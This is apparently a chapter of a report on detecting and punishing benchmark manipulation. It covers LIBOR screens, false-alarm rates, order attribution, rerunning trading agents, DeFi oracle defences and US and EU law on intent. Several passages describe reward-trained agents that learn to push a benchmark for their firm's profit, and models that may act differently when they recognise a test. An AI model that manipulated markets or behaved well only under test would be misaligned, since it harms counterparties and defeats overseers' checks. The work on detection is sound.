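A screen is a statistical test that searches prices, quotes or volumes for patterns that honest trading would rarely produce. Screens found signs of possible LIBOR manipulation four years before Barclays settled. Abrantes-Metz and Sokol write in *The Lessons from Libor for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing* that The Wall Street Journal started the screening in April and May 2008 by comparing banks' submissions with the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default. That August, *LIBOR Manipulation?*, by Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, reported further anomalies. The table lists the main patterns, each with an innocent cause that could produce it.

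| Pattern | In the LIBOR data | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low variance | The rate hardly moved from at least January 2007 until the crisis that August, while comparable rates did | The US central bank held its own target rate steady throughout |
| Clustering | Most banks submitted identical rates for most of that time, though their credit risk differed | Banks with few loans to go by looked at one another's published submissions |
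| Gap from a related rate | From January 2008, submissions were too low for the price of default insurance | Insurance prices also rise when investors are nervous |

The gap turned out to be the best clue, since managers at Barclays had told submitters to keep their rates low during the crisis. The steady rate of 2007 is weaker evidence, because the Barclays settlement concerned traders' requests and low submissions, not an agreement to keep LIBOR steady. None of these screens would catch the small lie described earlier, a submission shifted by two basis points to please a trader.

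The LIBOR case supports the claim that a screen can tell investigators where to look, but that they then need messages and trading records to prove anything. Abrantes-Metz and Sokol go further, arguing that any bank or authority that had run a screen would probably have found the wrongdoing. But a newspaper had in effect run one by May 2008, and the first settlement came in June 2012. *Recent Successes of Screens for Conspiracies and Manipulations* (Abrantes-Metz, 2014) describes how investigations followed the early screens and spread from dollar LIBOR to Euribor, yen LIBOR and TIBOR.

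The low-variance screen comes from ordinary price-fixing. Competition Policy International's *LIBOR, Screening & Reform* illustrates it with the price of frozen perch, which was steadier while sellers colluded than after they resumed competing. For benchmarks such as Libor and Euribor, however, economists quoted in the University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) concluded that unusually high volatility can be a sign of collusion. The two findings are compatible because colluding fish sellers all want the same high price every day, whereas derivatives traders may want a high rate on Monday and a low one on Tuesday.

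Abrantes-Metz and Sokol list six requirements for a screen, including a theory of the cheating it is meant to detect and a clean comparison, such as a rate that the suspects could not have influenced. Screening for learning agents also requires choosing a theory of the cheating. The speculators that held back in Dou and colleagues' quiet markets made prices respond less to news, while those that planned ahead made prices overshoot. A test designed to detect unusually calm prices would therefore miss the speculators that planned ahead.

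Screens may matter more for agents than they did for banks. Competition authorities catch many cartels by offering a lighter penalty to the first member that confesses, and Abrantes-Metz (2013), in *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens*, argued that authorities should also search for cartels themselves. If trading programs learn to coordinate without any agreement, their owners may not know it, so nobody can confess. A screen could still flag the resulting prices, but it couldn't show whether anyone had agreed to anything. Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2012), in *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, describe screens only as signals of possible cheating and of who may be involved.

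### Reversals and related markets

When a benchmark is built from trades, an investigator can also check whether prices that rise inside the calculation window tend to fall after it. In the oil example, buying 50,000 barrels raises the price by 50 cents by the end of the window, and the price then falls back.

One day's data would prove little. Suppose that news typically moves the oil price by 30 cents (one standard deviation) during the half-hour window and by the same amount in the half hour after it. A 50-cent rise followed by a 50-cent fall would then not be unusual. If someone pushed the price by 50 cents every day, up on some days and down on others, and it reversed after the window, the moves during and after the window would have a correlation of about −0.74, which could be detected with a few weeks of data. If the manipulator acted on only one day in twenty, the correlation would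 be about −0.12, and it would take roughly 270 trading days, more than a year, to distinguish it from chance.

Honest trading also produces reversals, as can happen after the month-end rush at the 4 p.m. currency fix. The VIX reversed within hours on 5 August 2024 without any known manipulator. The reversal test also misses manipulation that has a lasting effect on the price.

Comparing the benchmark with a related market removes much of the noise, because news usually moves both. Suppose the gap between the oil benchmark and the price of oil for delivery a month later has a standard deviation of 5 cents. The manipulator's 25-cent distortion is less than one standard deviation of the oil price, but five standard deviations of the gap. If arbitrageurs move the later-delivery price by half as much, the gap changes by only 12.5 cents, or two and a half standard deviations.

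The comparison is easy when the same asset trades in two places. USDe's price of 65 cents on Binance was plainly wrong because it traded near $1 elsewhere at the time. The comparison is harder when the second market is only similar, because the result depends on what investigators consider normal, as it did in the dispute over the VIX.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if distortion is rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 100 benchmarks for 250 trading days, and 25 of the 25,000 calculation windows are distorted. If the detector catches 90% of the distorted windows and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones, it gives about 22 true alarms and 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 23 is real.

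Reducing the false alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few distortions. The table keeps the catch rate at 90% and varies only the false alarm rate.

| Honest windows wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 22 | 500 | 4% |
| 0.2% | About 22 | 50 | 31% |
| 0.02% | About 22 | 5 | 82% |

A regulator could also run a different test on the flagged windows. If the second test has the same error rates as the original detector and their mistakes are unrelated, about 20 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. But the mistakes are often related. If half of the original detector's false alarms come from month-end hedging, which always sets off both tests, about 255 false alarms remain.

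Counting how often each trader is flagged can also narrow the search. A trader with a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged in each of a year's 250 windows would collect about five flags by chance, so 20 would stand out. This works less well for a trader whose honest business looks suspicious in the same way every month. Manipulators also adapt to detectors, at some cost to themselves, so a detector may catch a smaller share of them than it did when tested on old cases.

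The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices US wholesale gas and electricity markets, publishes figures on how many of its own alarms lead to further action, including figures for its 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September 2025.

| Stage | Gas | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews by surveillance staff | About 1,780 | 1,920 |
| Cases that staff examined more closely | 24 | 36 |
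| Referrals to investigators | 1 | 10 |

The reviews cover only some of the alarms. Pierce Atwood's *FERC Releases Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Enforcement Report* says that screens tripped several hundred thousand times that year, while the agency opened 19 new investigations. These figures show how much human work comes between an alarm and an accusation. If each of the 522 alarms in the example took an analyst one day, two analysts would spend the whole year on them. The FERC figures don't measure the rate of false alarms, because dropping a case doesn't show that the trading was honest.

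### Joining trades to positions

Suppose the alarm was correct and the exchange's records show that one firm bought 50,000 barrels during the window. The purchase looks the same whether or not the firm meant to move the benchmark. The table uses the earlier formula for the net gain to compare three firms that might have sent those orders.

| Firm | Barrels on which it gains from a higher benchmark | Net result of the purchase |
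|---|---|---|
| A refinery that needs the oil | 0 | −$12,500 |
| A bank that promised a client 50,000 barrels at the benchmark price | 50,000 | $0 |
| A manipulator | 100,000 | +$12,500 |

The bank also has a linked position, but it buys exactly what it owes, so it gains nothing when its purchases push up the price. Investigators should worry about the part of a linked position that the purchases don't cover, and they need to see the whole position to measure it. If they can see only half of the manipulator's contracts, its purchases will appear to cover its position, as the bank's do.

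Jordan Hinds of FERC's surveillance staff described the energy version, called "cross product manipulation", in a training talk (Hinds 2021, *Case Study*). A firm loses money trading physical gas or power, or using pipelines and storage, in order to raise the value of a financial position. The losing trade and the winning position usually appear in different databases.

Several things keep those databases apart. An exchange sees the orders sent to it, but the linked contract may be on another exchange or may be a private agreement between two firms. Another company in the same group may hold that contract under a different identifier. Regulators also divide the work by product or by country. FERC's surveillance division does better than most because it covers physical energy markets and related financial products together. Even so, Crowell & Moring's *What 2025 Enforcement Actions Show About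 FERC's Priorities* notes that when prices are high or weather is extreme, FERC staff may ask the Intercontinental Exchange or the traders themselves for more information.

A regulator can lack legal authority even when the data are available. FERC accused BP of selling gas at a loss at the Houston Ship Channel after Hurricane Ike in 2008 to lower a local price index that its financial contracts depended on. A US appeals court upheld the finding of manipulation in 2022 but ruled that FERC had no power over trades in gas that stayed within Texas. FERC later approved the return of $13.6 million in penalties, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Office of Enforcement*.

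Having records of both trades and positions doesn't settle the matter either, since two Indian reviews of Jane Street's trades reportedly found no manipulation in a period for which SEBI later alleged it. Matching trades to positions also can't help with an agent that profits from price impact alone, because it has no linked position. If agents at several firms have learned to move a price together, each firm's records may look unremarkable until someone combines them.

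### Why orders seldom show who decided

Once investigators have found the firm, they may not know whether a person or a model chose the trades. The speed of the trades is a poor guide because professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays", according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

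The timing and size of orders mostly reflect the program that executed them, rather than who or what decided to trade. A fund manager who decides to buy a million shares will normally give the order to a program, which splits it into thousands of small orders timed to the millisecond. If a language model makes the same decision and uses the same program, the exchange receives the same kind of orders. People also manually enter trades that a model recommended.

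Wilinski, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents*, tested how well software can identify a trader's type from its orders under good conditions. They simulated a market with 1,590 traders of 15 types, such as market makers, trend followers and traders who know the asset's true value. They knew each trader's true type, which an investigator would not. A support vector machine, a common classification method, was right 85% of the time when trained on nine measurements from earlier studies, such as order size and the share of cancelled orders. Adding nine more, mostly about how orders related to recent price trends, raised its accuracy to 99%.

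These figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because two-thirds of the traders placed orders at random and were easy to recognise. The next table excludes those traders. Its figures for unmixed orders come from the accuracy that Wilinski and colleagues report for each type of trader. For the mixed orders, they combined each remaining trader's activity with that of two random traders, much as a real account might contain several people's trades.

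| Measurements | Traders' own orders | Mixed with random orders |
|---|---|---|
| The usual nine | 59% | 58% |
| All eighteen | 97% | 91% |

The choice of measurements mattered much more than the mixing. With only the usual nine measurements, the method identified none of the traders who knew the asset's true value, though a neural network recognised some of them. Some of the extra measurements used the dates when that value jumped, which an investigator would not always know. Real data also lack correct labels, so the software has to group traders by similarity, and Wilinski and colleagues warn that such groups can be misleading.

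None of the 15 types was "human" or "AI", and that distinction should be harder to draw because a person and a model can follow the same strategy, whereas a market maker and a trend follower do different things. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a laboratory-style market and found that they did not trade as people do, so behaviour may still help to tell them apart. However, a difference between averages is weak evidence about one account. A detector trained on one model could also fail on the next, because language models differ greatly, as Luna and DeepSeek did in Wang and Saxena's hoax tests.

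### Identifiers and decision logs

Better evidence has to come from records that link an order to the person or system that chose it. European law requires some of these records, while others are only ideas.

| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| A code on each order for the responsible person or algorithm | Required in the EU and UK, and in use |
| A record of material changes to an algorithm | Required in the EU |
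| A full log of a model's inputs and answers | Proposed, and rare even in research |
| Rerunning an agent without its linked position | Proposed |
| Comparing an agent with one that only executes orders | Used in research on trading costs, proposed for surveillance |

The UK version of an EU rule, *Article 2 Identification of the relevant parties*, makes trading venues record the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision behind every order, and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. This separates the fund manager from the program that split up the order. The order itself carries a short number. Equiduct's *Record Keeping Specification*, written for members of a European share-trading venue, explains that members also send a list matching each number to a person's national identifier or an algorithm's code. An investigator can then find every order in a calculation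 window that is linked to the same algorithm's code.

The code shows that an algorithm made the decision, but not whether the algorithm was a ten-line rule or a large language model. The firm also fills in the decision field itself. Under the FCA's *Annex II Content and format of order records*, it leaves the field blank if no person or algorithm inside the firm made the decision. If a hedge fund's agent sends orders through a broker, the broker's record therefore identifies the fund but not the agent.

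Human involvement makes the records harder to interpret. ESMA considers an order algorithmic if a program set its price, size or timing, even if a trader had to approve it. But if a program only points out an opportunity and a person places the order without an algorithm, ESMA doesn't count it as algorithmic trading. The records could therefore attribute an order to a person even if the trader followed a chatbot's advice exactly.

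A code also has to identify the right version of the program. EU firms must date, approve and record every material change to an algorithm, and ESMA says they should consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody tested. Supervisors already struggle to link bad conduct to one strategy when a firm runs several algorithms. The rules behind the briefing do not specifically address AI.

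None of these records shows why a model placed an order. To find out, the firm would have to save the model's inputs, including prices, documents, holdings and instructions, as well as its output and the exact version used. *The Agentic Regulator* proposes a larger system in which monitoring modules run beside each trading model, the firm collects their data, regulators run agents that look for dangerous patterns across firms, and independent auditors check the results.

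The regulators' agents in that proposal would receive anonymised data, which would protect firms' secrets and might be enough to show that many models were selling at once. To match trades to linked positions, however, the agents would need each firm to have the same code name in every dataset. A regulator would also need a way to identify the firm behind a code name when an alarm seemed serious.

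### Rerunning the agent

If the firm has kept the agent and its inputs, investigators could test more directly whether the agent would have bought those barrels without the linked position. They would run the agent through the same window twice, once with the original inputs and once with every trace of the position removed, and compare the orders. *Limit Order Book Simulation and Trade Evaluation with K-Nearest-Neighbor Resampling* (2024) describes a strategy as a rule that turns the state of the order book and the trader's private information, such as its holdings, into orders. In those terms, the test keeps the order book the same and changes only the private information.

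Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so comparing one run with the linked position to one run without it isn't enough. Suppose the amount an agent buys has a standard deviation of 20,000 barrels across runs, and the position makes it buy 10,000 more on average. It would take about 32 runs with the position and 32 without it for that difference to reach two standard errors.

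Simulating the market's response is also difficult, because once the agent places an order that it didn't place on the day, recorded prices no longer show what would have happened next. Researchers who train trading agents have the same problem. *Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data* (2024) proposes jumping to another moment in the historical data that matches the market after the agent's action. Another solution is to resample from the most similar past moments. Both methods depend on close matches, and there may be few for an unusual attempt to move the price in a thin market.

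A difference between the two sets of runs would be strong evidence that the position influenced the agent, but finding no difference would not rule that out. The agent in the earlier example never saw its firm's contracts, but it learned to buy 20,000 barrels every day because its reward included the firm's total profit. Removing the contracts from its inputs would therefore not change its behaviour. Investigators would have to retrain it with a reward that excluded the contracts, which is expensive and requires the original training set-up. An agent might also behave differently if it recognised the test, as Breeden said some models do.

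Comparing the agent with an execution-only baseline, a trader that receives only the client's order, would catch that case. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) includes a simple trader of this type in its simulated market, which buys or sells a large position at a constant speed. If clients had ordered no oil, the baseline would buy none, and client orders would not explain the agent's 20,000 barrels a day.

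When an agent fills real client orders, whether its trading looks suspicious depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a client wants 60,000 barrels over two hours. A trader buying at a steady rate would buy 15,000 in the half-hour calculation window, so an agent that bought 50,000 there looks suspicious. But if the client had asked for the benchmark price, the right baseline would be a trader who bought all 60,000 in the window, and the agent's purchases would look normal. Investigators would therefore need the client's instructions as well as the orders.

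Investigators could strengthen the comparison by repeating it over many days. If the firm gained from a higher benchmark on half of the days and from a lower one on the other half, an honest agent's departures from the baseline should match the firm's interest about 50 times in 100. Chance alone would produce 65 or more matches less than once in 500 tries. Shearer and colleagues could make clean comparisons because they ran the same simulated market with and without manipulation. An investigator would have to build the version without manipulation from the firm's own records, including its linked positions.

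### Detection on blockchains

Linking trades to positions should be easier on a blockchain, where the purchases that raise a token's price and the loan that follows are both public. In the Pendle case, an analyst connected the buyer to the main liquidator using records of who had paid whose transaction fees. But a public account doesn't include its owner's name, and no field in the transaction shows whether a person or a model decided to send it.

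Much of the research has therefore focused on finding weak programs before an attack or blocking a false price during one. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) does both. It follows a price from when an oracle creates it to when another value replaces it, and finds that the best point for an attacker to intervene is when the oracle selects the data it will use.

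In their most striking result, a defence cut the error in a price feed from 55.56% to under 5%. The result comes from one simulated pool that held 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens, which makes the price $2,000 per ether. The attacker sells 50 ether into the pool. To keep the product of the two amounts constant, the pool must end up with 150 ether and about 133,333 dollar tokens, so the price falls to $888.89. An oracle that reads the pool's price at that instant reports the full 55.56% fall.

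The defended oracle uses a time-weighted average price (TWAP) and stops reporting when the pool's price is more than 10% away from that average. In the simulation, the average stayed within 5% of the fair price and the stop worked. The first result follows almost directly from averaging, since a price 55.56% too low puts the average off by 4.6% if it counts for one of twelve equal intervals. If it counted for three, the average would be off by about 14%.

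The experiment confirms that an average and a stop can block a brief, violent push in one pool, but it provides little evidence about the other attacks on DeFi. The 2.8% drop that set off the Pendle liquidations is well within the stop's 10% limit, as is the similar error at Aave. The stop would not have protected Bonzo Lend if it had checked only the SAUCE market, which the attacker never touched. A genuine crash of more than 10% would also trip the stop, leaving a lending program without a price just when it might need to sell collateral. The defence also doesn't identify the person or program behind a price it blocks.

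Xiong and colleagues also built a scanner for contract code. It traces every price that comes from a pool or an oracle through the program and flags the contract if the program uses the price without enough checks. They tested it on 160 contracts, 52 of them flawed. The reported rates imply that it found 48 of the 52 and wrongly flagged 5 of the 108 sound ones.

The scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, was 48 out of 53, or about 91%. The paper reports it as 94.38%, but that figure is the scanner's accuracy, the share of all 160 test contracts that it judged correctly. Precision would be far lower in live use, because a third of the test contracts were flawed and real flaws are much rarer. Anthropic's agents searched 2,849 new contracts and found two flaws. At the rate of wrong flags in its test, the scanner would raise about 130 false alarms on the same contracts.

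## Who is responsible when no person intended the distortion

Suppose investigators have traced a distorted oil benchmark to one firm's agent. The agent bought 50,000 barrels in the calculation window while the firm held contracts on 100,000, and reruns show that it would have bought far less without those contracts. The firm's emails show that staff wanted good returns and never discussed the benchmark. The other side of the contracts still lost $25,000. Whether the firm faces a penalty depends largely on what knowledge or intent the law requires.

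### What US law requires

Several US rules could apply, and they require different mental states.

| US rule | What the trader or firm must have done | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation of commodities | Caused an artificial price | Intent to cause it |
| Fraud-based manipulation of commodities | Used a deceptive or manipulative scheme | Intent or recklessness |
| Disorderly trading in the closing period | Disregarded orderly trading while a settlement price was forming | Intent or recklessness |
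| Spoofing of futures | Placed an order and meant to cancel it | Intent |
| Fraud-based manipulation of securities | Used a deceptive or manipulative scheme | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness |
| CFTC supervision rule | Failed to supervise its trading business diligently | None |

Until 2010 the CFTC relied mainly on the ban in the first row. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) explains that the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's financial reform law, changed several provisions on proof of intent and added a fraud provision to the commodity law. The fraud provision requires only recklessness. A trader is reckless if the danger was so obvious that they must have been aware of it, which is much worse than carelessness.

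Violations of the older ban are hard to prove even against people. The trading firm DRW repeatedly bid for a little-traded interest-rate future in the minutes that set its settlement price, while holding a large position that gained from a higher one. There were often no trades, so the bids determined the price. The CFTC sued, and in 2018 Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW, holding that wanting to influence the price was not the same as intending to create an artificial one. DRW believed the contract was worth more than the settlement price, and any seller could have accepted its bids.

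US courts normally attribute to a company the intent of the employees who acted for it. When a program follows fixed rules, prosecutors can look for the person who chose them. In the first US criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, the programmer who had written Michael Coscia's software testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would work as decoys, and the jury convicted Coscia. But prosecutors failed to convict Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Navinder Sarao, the London spoofer active on the day of the 2010 flash crash. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

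If an agent learned by trial and error to overpay in the window, its programmers could truthfully testify that they had asked only for profit. Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, examined such cases in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price* (2016). According to Mizuta's summary, Scopino thought that people who build an AI trader without intending manipulation may escape liability under US law if it then manipulates the market. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) still listed proving intent among the main challenges for regulators when an algorithm develops the trading pattern itself.

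US law also requires a manipulative act, and courts disagree about what counts as one. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and colleagues, 2018) describes a sharp split among federal appeals courts over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation. In 2001, one court accepted that ordinary trades could be manipulative because of the trader's purpose, while another required something beyond the trades themselves that misled the market.

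The oil agent's trades might not count as manipulation under either approach. If a trade's purpose makes it manipulative, a court has to find that purpose in a firm whose staff had none. If the trades must also mislead, the agent's purchases may not qualify, because it bought real barrels at prices sellers had posted.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent. It prohibits trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level. A regulator can impose an administrative fine without proving intent. The trader has a defence only if the trades had a legitimate reason and followed a practice that the national regulator had formally accepted, and regulators have accepted very few such practices.

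The regulation also prohibits supplying false inputs to a benchmark if the supplier knew or ought to have known that they were false, and any other behaviour that manipulates the benchmark's calculation. An annex lists warning signs, including trades that move a reference price around the time of its calculation and price changes that soon reverse. The oil agent's trades would show both, although under the annex such signs are not proof in themselves. A brief distortion can count as manipulation. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the previous law, that a price didn't have to stay artificial for any minimum time.

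Intent still matters in criminal cases, because a separate EU directive requires member states to make market manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. An EU regulator could therefore fine the oil company, but probably no one would go to prison. The maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover.

UK law resembles the EU's in this respect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that market manipulation requires intent in the US but not in the UK. It adds that US courts treat intent as key evidence even under consumer protection laws that don't formally require it. Courts could easily come to rely on intent in benchmark cases too. A refinery that needs 50,000 barrels raises the oil price exactly as much as the agent does, and it is hard to explain why only one of those prices is artificial without asking why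 each firm bought.

A weaker intent requirement does not guarantee deterrence either. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that liability under the Market Abuse Regulation can fail to deter manipulation by AI because wrongdoers may not bear the costs they impose on others.

#### The benchmark rules since January 2026

The EU's Benchmarks Regulation applies to administrators and the firms that contribute data, not to everyone who trades. Administrators must check their input data and report suspected manipulation to their regulator, whatever the trader intended. Until the end of 2025, the regulation covered nearly every benchmark used in EU financial products, with lighter rules for small benchmarks.

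Since 1 January 2026, the EU Benchmarks Regulation has mainly covered critical benchmarks such as Euribor, significant benchmarks, EU climate benchmarks and certain commodity benchmarks. A benchmark is significant if financial products worth at least €50 billion refer to it, or if a regulator designates it. Some administrators of smaller benchmarks can choose to remain under the rules.

After the change, manipulating a small benchmark is still illegal under the Market Abuse Regulation when a financial instrument depends on that benchmark. But many administrators no longer have a duty under the Benchmarks Regulation to look for manipulation and report it. Small benchmarks may well come from thin markets, where pushing the price is most profitable.

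### A definition based on conduct

Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman propose a broader change in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, which builds on the simulated manipulators described earlier. They would define manipulation by what a trader does instead of what the trader intends, and put more effort into preventing it. They would also combine lower burdens of proof with lighter penalties, and make brokers act as gatekeepers.

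In the oil case, investigators applying a test based on conduct could determine from trade and position records whether the firm paid more in the window than the oil was worth, whether its purchases raised the benchmark, and whether it gained more on its contracts than it lost on the oil. The agent's purchase would fail the test whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network had chosen it.

Lighter penalties are reasonable if the law no longer requires a guilty mind, but they weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a firm that expected to gain $12,500 and had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being fined would be deterred only by a fine above $1.25 million. Suppose the regulator notices one push in 50 and wins half of those cases. If a lower burden of proof let it win every case, the necessary fine would fall to $625,000. The fine could fall further only if regulators also noticed more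 of the pushes, so the proposal depends on better detection as well as easier proof.

Prevention is more promising for agents than for people, because a firm can test an agent before it trades. The firm could, for example, put the agent in a simulated market with and without a position linked to the benchmark, and change the reward if the position made the agent buy more in the benchmark window. A human trader who planned to manipulate a benchmark would behave well in such a test, and some agents might too if they recognised it.

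Brokers can stop orders before they reach an exchange. US brokers that provide market access must already have controls to limit the risks of that access, and EU firms that arrange or execute trades must report suspicious orders. But a broker that handles the oil purchases may not see the contracts that make them suspicious. Large trading firms can also be exchange members themselves, and a trader on a blockchain may not use a broker.

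### Whether existing law is enough

One reply to these proposals is that recklessness already covers the worst cases. A firm might reward an agent for gains on its oil contracts, let it trade in the window when their settlement price is set, and never test what it does there. Research since 2020 has shown that agents can learn to manipulate in such conditions, so the firm would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the manipulation. It would struggle even more if an exchange had warned it about earlier trades.

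A rule that bases responsibility on whether a firm knew of a risk can discourage firms from looking for risks. A firm that tests its agent and finds a problem has to fix it or knowingly take the risk, while one that never tests may be able to argue that it was merely careless.

Supervision duties deal with this better, because failing to test can itself be the violation. Scopino's article covers claims under the CFTC's Regulation 166.3, the supervision rule in the table. The SEC took a similar approach to the broker Knight Capital, whose faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in 2012 and cost the firm about $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls without having to show that anyone meant to disrupt the market.

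The CFTC's rule applies only to firms that must register with the agency, which leaves out some firms that trade their own money. A firm with careful procedures could also satisfy the rule even if its agent moved a benchmark. That may be fair to the firm, but the people on the other side of its contracts would still have lost money.

#### The honest hedger

A test that does not require intent could also catch honest hedging. Suppose a bank promises to sell a client 100,000 barrels at the benchmark price. It buys 50,000 from another client at $60 in the morning and the other 50,000 in the window. The window purchases raise the benchmark to $60.25. The table compares the bank with the manipulator and with a bank that buys everything in the window.

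| | Manipulator | Bank that buys half early | Bank that buys everything in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrels that gain from a higher benchmark | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Barrels bought in the window | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Benchmark | $60.25 | $60.25 | $60.50 |
| Firm's net gain | $12,500 | $12,500 | $0 |

The bank that buys half early has the same linked position, the same purchases in the window and the same profit as the manipulator. But its client pays $25,000 less than if the bank had bought everything in the window. A rule based only on conduct in the window would penalise the bank for using the method that served its client better.

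A regulator could avoid this by exempting purchases that fill a client's order. The exemption would need limits, because the currency traders who rigged the 4 p.m. fix also had real client orders and bought early. They differed from legitimate hedgers partly in why they chose the timing and what they told one another. Intent is hard to prove, but a law that ignores it needs detailed rules to distinguish legitimate hedging from manipulation.

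### Mango Markets and trades that a program allowed

Avraham Eisenberg's prosecution for the 2022 attack on Mango Markets raised a different question, whether a trade can be illegal if the platform's software accepted it. His intentions were comparatively clear, since he had pushed up the price of the MNGO token to borrow against it and publicly defended this as a trading strategy. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

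On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and they had not shown a sufficient link to New York. That left the Justice Department to decide whether to retry him on those counts, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported.

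The judge found no false statement, so he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Mango had no terms of service, and no evidence at trial showed that pressing its "borrow" button included a promise to repay. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had at least implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge replied that the platform measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

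Prosecutors have appealed against the acquittal. In a brief of 22 December 2025, they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intent to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also pointed out that people could change or pause Mango's code, and compared it to the software banks use to approve loans.

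The ruling is narrower than "code is law", the idea that anything a program permits is allowed. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that Mango's functions mattered only for what Eisenberg did on Mango. The court judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms by its effect on the broader market. The treatment of trading on other platforms matters more for benchmarks, because an agent that pushes a price on one exchange to profit from a contract elsewhere could not use the contract platform's rules as an excuse.

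A second New York case tested whether a program can be the victim of a lie. The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took $25 million in cryptocurrency in 12 seconds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. They took it from people whose bots carried out "sandwich attacks", in which a bot sees another user's pending purchase, buys first to raise the price and sells straight afterwards.

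The brothers lured the bots with bait transactions and used an invalid signature to make Ethereum software reveal the bots' orders. Prosecutors called both steps deception. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, the defence cited Eisenberg's acquittal and argued that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades.

The jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers because she found that every charge depended on fraud and that they had not lied, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026). She did not decide whether they had broken some other law.

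These rulings make wire fraud charges poorly suited to cases where an agent exploits a price feed. The Bonzo Lend attacker also used an invalid signature, and a defence lawyer could now cite two acquittals. Manipulation charges fit better when the agent has moved a market price, but prosecutors must prove that somebody acted with intent or recklessness. Eisenberg planned his trades himself, but if an agent had found the same sequence on its own, prosecutors would have to show what its owner knew about the agent beforehand.

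### What official bodies published in 2026

IOSCO, which issued the 2013 benchmark principles, published a *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* on 25 May 2026. It covers every type of AI system, including agents, throughout the system's life, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Its non-binding tools help supervisors oversee firms they already regulate. They create no new offence and don't determine whose intent counts when an agent manipulates a price.

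The toolkit warns that "autonomy and control issues" and new forms of manipulation may emerge, as quoted in Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk*. The article lists the toolkit's supervisory approaches as governance, risk management, disclosure, record keeping, reporting and metrics for tracking how widely firms use AI. None of these is specific to benchmarks, but better records would help with the oil case, because an investigator who has the agent's reward, test results and linked positions can judge whether the firm was reckless, even if nobody intended the push.

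IOSCO's next step is to review how firms handle governance, disclosure and record keeping for AI. It collected responses until 26 June, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). IOSCO could use the review to ask firms whether they test agents with benchmark-linked positions included in the reward. Supervisors may have less opportunity to use IOSCO's toolkit for small EU benchmarks, however, because many administrators of these benchmarks stopped being covered by the benchmark rules in January.

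The Financial Stability Board also took up AI agents in June, and Singapore set out safeguards for them in July. The FIX Trading Community, an industry group that maintains a standard message format for electronic trading, has argued that existing controls on trading algorithms carry over to agents. This is reasonable for runaway programs, because a limit on order size or a switch that stops all trading works the same way whether a fixed rule or a language model sends the orders.

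This argument is less convincing for benchmarks. The oil agent buys about 1,700 barrels a minute and raises the price by less than 1% over half an hour, so ordinary limits on order size and price might never stop it. A firm would need a control that compares the agent's purchases in the calculation window with the contracts that settle on the resulting benchmark.
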